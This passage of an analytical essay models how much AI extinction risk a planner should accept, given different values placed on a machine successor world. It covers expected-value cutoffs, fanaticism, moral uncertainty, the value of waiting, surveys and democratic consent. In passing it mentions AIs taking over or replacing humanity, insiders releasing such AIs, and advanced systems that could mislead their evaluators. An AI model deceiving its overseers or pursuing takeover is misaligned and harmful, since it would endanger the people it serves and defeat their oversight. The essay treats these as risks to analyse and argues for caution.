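which is true for every probability. The expected value of building the AI is −5·(1 − δ). It rises from −5 if the AI is perfectly safe to 0 if it is certain to kill everyone. The planner would pay to make the AI more dangerous, and would welcome an asteroid for the same reason. The ratio r is zero here, just as in Jones's model, but the planner wants the opposite outcome.

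Many people take a conclusion like this as proof that something is wrong with the valuation. It implies that billions of people should be killed for their own good, or for the good of others, when most of them want to live. It also contradicts the evidence behind the growth models. Jones's value of 6 for a year of American life comes from what people will give up to stay alive, so a planner who puts the value of human life below zero has to overrule their judgment or find enough suffering elsewhere to outweigh the value of their lives.

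A defender of this valuation could still reject the killing. Torres finds that most pro-extinctionists do, since they think humanity should end only by choice. In the model, their view requires a penalty, L, for the killing. If L is below 5, the planner still prefers extinction. If L is between 5 and 10, the planner prefers a safe AI but accepts any risk, because even extinction is better than the no-AI world. The planner limits the risk only if L is above 10. At L = 20, the successor world is worth −20 and the cutoff is 5/15, or 33%. The cutoff would be the same if the successor world were worth −20 because its machines suffered.

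Negative scores can also come from the shape of a utility curve. At γ = 2, Jones's formula gives 7 − 1/c, which is below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Torres cites an estimate that 1.4 billion children live on $6.85 a day or less. At $6.85 a day, a year of life is worth −9 under this formula and about +3 under log utility. Sotala and Gloor mention a study in which people living in slums were satisfied with many parts of their lives, which is hard to reconcile with a value of −9. Jones calibrated the curve to average Americans, and it shouldn't be used to judge whether very poor people's lives are worth living.

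Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by ruling out negative human utility. But they list "physical or mental suffering from living in a dystopian world" under AI rule as one of the dangers, and their planner can't rate such a world as worse than extinction.

People who give suffering extra weight rarely draw the planner's conclusion. Tomasik (2015) writes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that spreading into space would probably increase total suffering, but he recommends making a spacefaring future better instead of trying to prevent it, because many other people care about it. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* likewise urges those who want less suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive.

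## When the value is uncertain or disputed

A planner who has weighed the arguments about the successor world may still think that r could be anything from far below zero to 100 or more. The cutoff formula takes a single value of r, and a planner who maximizes expected value uses the average. Extinction contributes δ·V_S to the value of building the AI, so replacing V_S with its average is the only change needed.

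### Averaging the ratio

Jones finds a cutoff of 4.9% at γ = 2. If a planner gives a 50% chance to r = 0, 30% to r = 0.5 and 20% to r = −2, the average r is 0 + 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25. This lowers the cutoff to 4.9% divided by 1.25, or 3.9%.

It is a mistake to work out a cutoff for each value of r and then average the cutoffs. The cutoffs here are 4.9%, 9.8% and 1.6%, with a weighted average of 5.7%. A planner who used that average would accept a 5% risk, although the expected loss would be 21 and a well-behaved AI would add only 17. As long as every possible r is below break-even, averaging the cutoffs always leads to accepting too much risk, because the cutoff rises steeply for good successors and falls slowly for bad ones.

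The probabilities must also be conditional on the catastrophe happening, since an AI that has killed everyone is less likely to be kind.

If V_A is uncertain too, the planner has to average each world's value before dividing. Suppose the successor world is worth 100 for certain, while the aligned-AI world is equally likely to be worth 100 or 1,000. A catastrophe then replaces a world worth 550 on average with one worth 100, so r is 100/550, or about 0.18. Averaging the two possible ratios, 1 and 0.1, would give 0.55, which is too high.

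### Small chances of enormous values

An average can depend almost entirely on its most extreme values. In the next table, the planner moves a little probability from r = 0 to either r = 100 or r = −100. The ratio is 100 for a trillion happy digital minds that exist only after extinction.

| Probability moved | Cutoff if moved to r = 100 | Cutoff if moved to r = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 3.9% |
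| 0.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2% | any risk | 1.5% |

If the planner moves 1% of the probability to each extreme, the two cancel and the cutoff returns to 3.9%. But with extremes of 10,000 and −10,000, the planner would accept any risk if the good extreme were more likely than the bad one by about one chance in 8,000, a difference too small for anyone to estimate.

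The average of r may not exist. If each doubling of r only halves its probability, every doubling adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. If negative values of r follow the same pattern, the planner has to subtract one infinite total from another, and the result is undefined.

Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of huge stakes decide everything. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, encounters this problem when counting expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people kills 8,000 on average, which seems a lot for one product launch. Counting the 10^16 future people in one of Bostrom's conservative estimates raises the figure to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a one-in-10^30 chance means trillions of expected deaths, and by that reasoning nobody could cross a street. Häggström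 gives the 8,000 serious weight but doesn't let the expected value settle the matter.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, say 0.1%, but the answer then depends on how finely the planner divides up the possibilities. A 1% chance of r = 100 passes the threshold as a single possibility, but is ignored if it is split evenly among a hundred slightly different machine civilizations, each with a 0.01% chance.

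Small risks also add up. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's Faust parameter, the highest probability of extinction they would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If every new model were allowed a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Ignoring each risk because it is small lets the total grow in the same way.

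Another remedy is to cap the value that any world can have. Jones's utility function already does this for a single life at γ = 2. If the planner caps the ratio at 10 and −10, moving 1% to the good extreme raises the cutoff only from 3.9% to 4.3%. But a cap of 50 would raise it to 6.5%, and it is hard to justify choosing one cap over the other. With the cap at 10, the planner also sees no difference between a world at r = −10 and one with a hundred times as much suffering, and so wouldn't give up anything to prevent the worse one.

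The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any way of ranking gambles has at least one of three drawbacks. It gives up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous, passes up enormous gains to avoid a minute extra risk, or ranks some options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### When moral theories use different scales

The planner may be uncertain about ethics rather than about the machines. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that only human welfare counts, which makes r = 0, and gives a 1% chance to the view that machine welfare counts equally, which makes r = 100. The average r is then 1, and the planner accepts any risk because of a theory the planner considers almost certainly false.

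This calculation assumes that a year of human life is worth the same under both theories. That isn't obviously right, because each theory ranks outcomes on its own scale and neither includes a way to convert between the two scales.

We could instead stretch or shrink the scales until the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same size under each theory. The theory with a 1% probability then has almost no effect, and the cutoff stays at 4.9%. If its probability is 30%, the cutoff rises to 8.6%. The planner accepts any level of risk, however high, only when the probability reaches about 49%.

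This is less fanatical, but a theory no longer gains influence when far more is at stake under it. The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add a human dystopia that is as bad under both theories as the machine world is good under the impartial theory. Neither building nor refusing the AI could lead to this dystopia, but adding it changes the scales, and the cutoff for the planner who is 99% sure doubles to 9.9%.

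The planner could avoid comparing scales by acting only on the most probable theory, but that would mean ignoring a 49% chance that the machines' suffering matters. The choice would also depend on how the planner divides up the theories, since splitting the most probable one into two versions can make another theory the most probable.

Another approach is to imagine delegates for each theory bargaining, with more votes for the more probable theories. In a single yes-or-no gamble, the delegates have nothing to trade. But if a later, safer launch is possible, the human-centred delegates could get survival and the impartial delegates could get their digital minds after a delay. Neither side would get its first choice, but both might prefer this to the gamble. There is no agreed procedure for this bargaining, and it doesn't produce a number for the formula.

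### Waiting to find out

If people refuse a risky AI today, they can usually still build it later, but nobody can reverse the decision to build it once it has replaced them. That gives the planner a reason to learn more about r before building the AI.

Suppose the risk is 10% and the successor world is equally likely to have r = 1 or r = 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the effective risk is 4%, so a planner who has to choose now builds the AI, for an expected gain of 3 over the no-AI world. A planner who could first find out which value is correct would do better:

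| True value | Gain from building | What the informed planner does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 17 | builds | 17 |
| r = 0.2 | −11 | refuses | 0 |
| Average | 3 | | 8 |

The answer is worth about 5 on this scale, or nearly a third of everything that a well-behaved AI would add. With Jones's discounting and 2% ordinary growth in the meantime, it would be worth waiting up to about 25 years for it. If the answer were due in ten years, the highest risk at which the planner would build today would drop from 12% to about 8%. (These figures assume that the AI gets no safer during the wait and that nothing else kills everyone.)

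Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) study a related problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society doesn't know whether a new technology will cause a disaster, but learns over time. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. The planner therefore adopts it gradually, typically speeding up as time passes without a disaster. If the damage would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster.

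Human extinction is an extreme version of their irreversible harm, because people would have no sector left to go back to. But their gradual approach works only if limited use brings limited danger, so it doesn't help with an AI that could take over while running in a single laboratory.

Research on r might show whether machines feel anything, but it can't show how many happy lives make up for a miserable one. New information is also useful only if it could change the decision. At a 10% risk and γ = 2, the decision depends only on whether the average r is above 0.51, so a discovery that raises it from zero to 0.3 makes no difference.

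Some of the evidence may come only from the advanced systems themselves, which could have reasons to mislead us. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, since some people will die before the AI arrives.

### Who accepts replacement

The models assume one planner with one r. In practice, a fairly small number of people decide which AIs to build, and their views on succession may be unusual.

A September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues that utilitarians have so much influence in AI companies that the US public should see them as a "severe insider threat". In its scenario, voters choose to limit AI's power and keep humans in control. Utilitarians inside a company might see this as locking in a bad future and release AIs capable of taking over. They could do this without wanting extinction, if they thought the risk was worth taking. The essay calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview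 that most people reject guide the technology, and suggests that the government could block that worldview's influence once AI research depends less on individual talent.

As evidence, the essay mostly cites personal and professional ties between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. These ties don't show what anyone thinks a successor world is worth, and the essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction. It also proposes that the government screen researchers by their moral philosophy, which would raise problems for democracy too.

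The essay also cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better than us and will improve the universe. He estimates that about another 5% would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive and species eventually die out anyway. Only the first group is making a claim about value, which is roughly that r is above 1. The second group's reason is compatible with any r, including a negative one.

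Critch (2024) gives a looser range in an earlier account, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch writes that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to feel okay with causing extinction in the service of other goals. All of these figures are one person's impressions rather than survey results, and people who talk to Critch about extinction may not be typical of the field.

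The 2024 post also lists motives that have little to do with a successor's welfare. Some people care more about their own goals than about humanity, some are fixated on the short term, and some think humanity deserves punishment. Others see AIs as children or romantic partners. An egoist can race to build AI without having any view about r, so counting the people who would accept replacement doesn't tell us how much they value the successor world.

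In the post, Critch gives a 50% chance that, after surviving the first advanced AIs, humanity gradually hands the economy to machines and dies out. Industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, could wither, while mining, construction and manufacturing can serve machines instead. Critch thinks this could happen even if only 1% to 10% of people tolerate it, as long as they grow more powerful as it proceeds. Society's effective r would then be the r of the people who own the machines.

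*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) examines why acceptance of AI replacing humans might spread whether or not the case for it is true. If it spreads this way among people who build AI, its popularity with them is only weak evidence that r is high.

### What surveys can say

Polls suggest that the public favours caution. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The most widely supported reasons against developing it concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. Such a pause implies a very low cutoff, but people could want one with almost any r, because they would be among those killed.

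Questions about AI welfare are closer to the planner's problem. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which people tended to support basic protections for sentient AIs but not stronger measures, such as joining a demonstration against their mistreatment. The public's moral concern was greater than the researchers or a group of forecasters had predicted. In the same research, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

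Polling by Public First found that only 30% of respondents would treat an AI equally even if it could feel on the same level as a human, and 25% would let a human-level AI refuse a task. Only 5% believed that today's most advanced AIs can feel pain, while 70% believed that a goldfish can.

These answers suggest that many people would give a feeling machine's welfare some weight, but less than a human's. They don't determine r, which also depends on how many machines there would be and how well they would live. Research on experts has a similar gap. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers how to manage the risk that future systems could suffer, which concerns how people should treat AIs while humans and AIs coexist.

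*Discussion Thread*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates that asking about replacement directly is harder than it sounds. The organizers asked whether it is better to prevent "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "we" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a world run by AIs could count as survival after every human had died. One participant ignored this definition because they found it too far from the ordinary meaning.

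The organizers considered counting AIs in the definition of extinction only if they were conscious or morally valuable. One participant objected that this would build a moral judgment into the question, and that people with different values might never agree on what counted as extinction. Participants also disagreed about whether preventing extinction would be good. Some expected the future to be good, one thought its value was negative and that preventing extinction would only make things worse, and one had no objection to humans or digital minds dying out as such.

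### A dispute about handing over decisions

A November 2026 argument about handing authority to AI is easily mistaken for evidence of AI leaders' views on succession. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also quoted him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

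Amodei rejected the report the same day, but Axios stood by its reporting. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

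Neither side's position implies a value for r, because both sides were arguing about futures in which people are alive. Someone can want a machine to make medical decisions because it would save human lives. Even a person who wanted AIs to govern could think a world without humans would be worthless.

### Whose ratio should count

A planner could average everyone's r, just as a planner who is uncertain about r averages its possible values. But if one citizen in a hundred believed that r was 100, the average would rise by about 1, and the cutoff in the earlier example would go from 3.9% to 20%. Anyone could therefore gain influence by reporting a more extreme number.

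A vote on each risky AI avoids this. If 50% of voters think r is 0, 30% think it is 0.5 and 20% think it is −2, a majority accepts risks up to 4.9%, and the one voter in a hundred who moves from 0 to 100 doesn't change that limit. Voters don't have to agree on r, since each can decide whether the risk is too high. Two voters could both have a Faust parameter of 2% even if one puts r at 0 and the other puts it at 0.5 but expects half as much benefit from AI.

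But a vote ignores how strongly people feel and leaves out everyone who can't take part, including future humans, whom Jones's planner counts, and the machines.

Häggström considers whether each person at risk should have to consent, as a patient does before an operation. Giving everyone a veto would block almost every large project, but it would be misleading to call the result informed consent if people had no way to opt out. Häggström concludes that AI companies instead need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

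This supports an objection to using any positive r in policy. A planner might believe that happy machines would make up for most of the loss from human extinction, but most of the people who would die might not. According to the objection, they should not have to face a 49% risk rather than a 4.9% one because someone else puts r at 0.9.

Defenders of a positive r can reply that setting r to zero is also a moral choice imposed on people who reject it. They are right, and zero isn't the cautious choice either. For someone who thinks r is −9, the published cutoff, which assumes zero, allows ten times as much risk as it should. If people refuse to discuss the successor's value, the cutoff still assumes zero, but no one has to defend that assumption.

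Still, setting r too low harms different people than setting it too high. If the planner uses zero when r is 0.9, people may refuse an AI that was worth the risk, and the machines of the successor world never come into existence, though a later government can reconsider. If the planner uses 0.9 when r is zero, living people face a much greater chance of death for the sake of beings who don't yet exist, and nobody can correct the error afterwards. Refusal also deprives living people of the benefits of AI, perhaps including longer lives, but those benefits are part of V_A and count in full at any r.

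A lopsided rule would reflect this difference by having the planner count bad successor worlds in full, and good ones only as far as the people at risk accept them as compensation. In the example with three possible values, replacing 0.5 with zero lowers the average r to −0.4 and the cutoff from 3.9% to 3.5%.

Counting machines' suffering but not their happiness makes more sense as a limit on what the planner may do with other people's lives than as a theory of value, though it may seem inconsistent. Similarly, a bank manager has no right to give customers' savings to a charity, even if the manager is right that the charity would do more good with the money than the customers would.

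The rule would also need a way for the people in danger to accept or refuse the risk. An election in one country can't provide that for the eight billion people who would share it.
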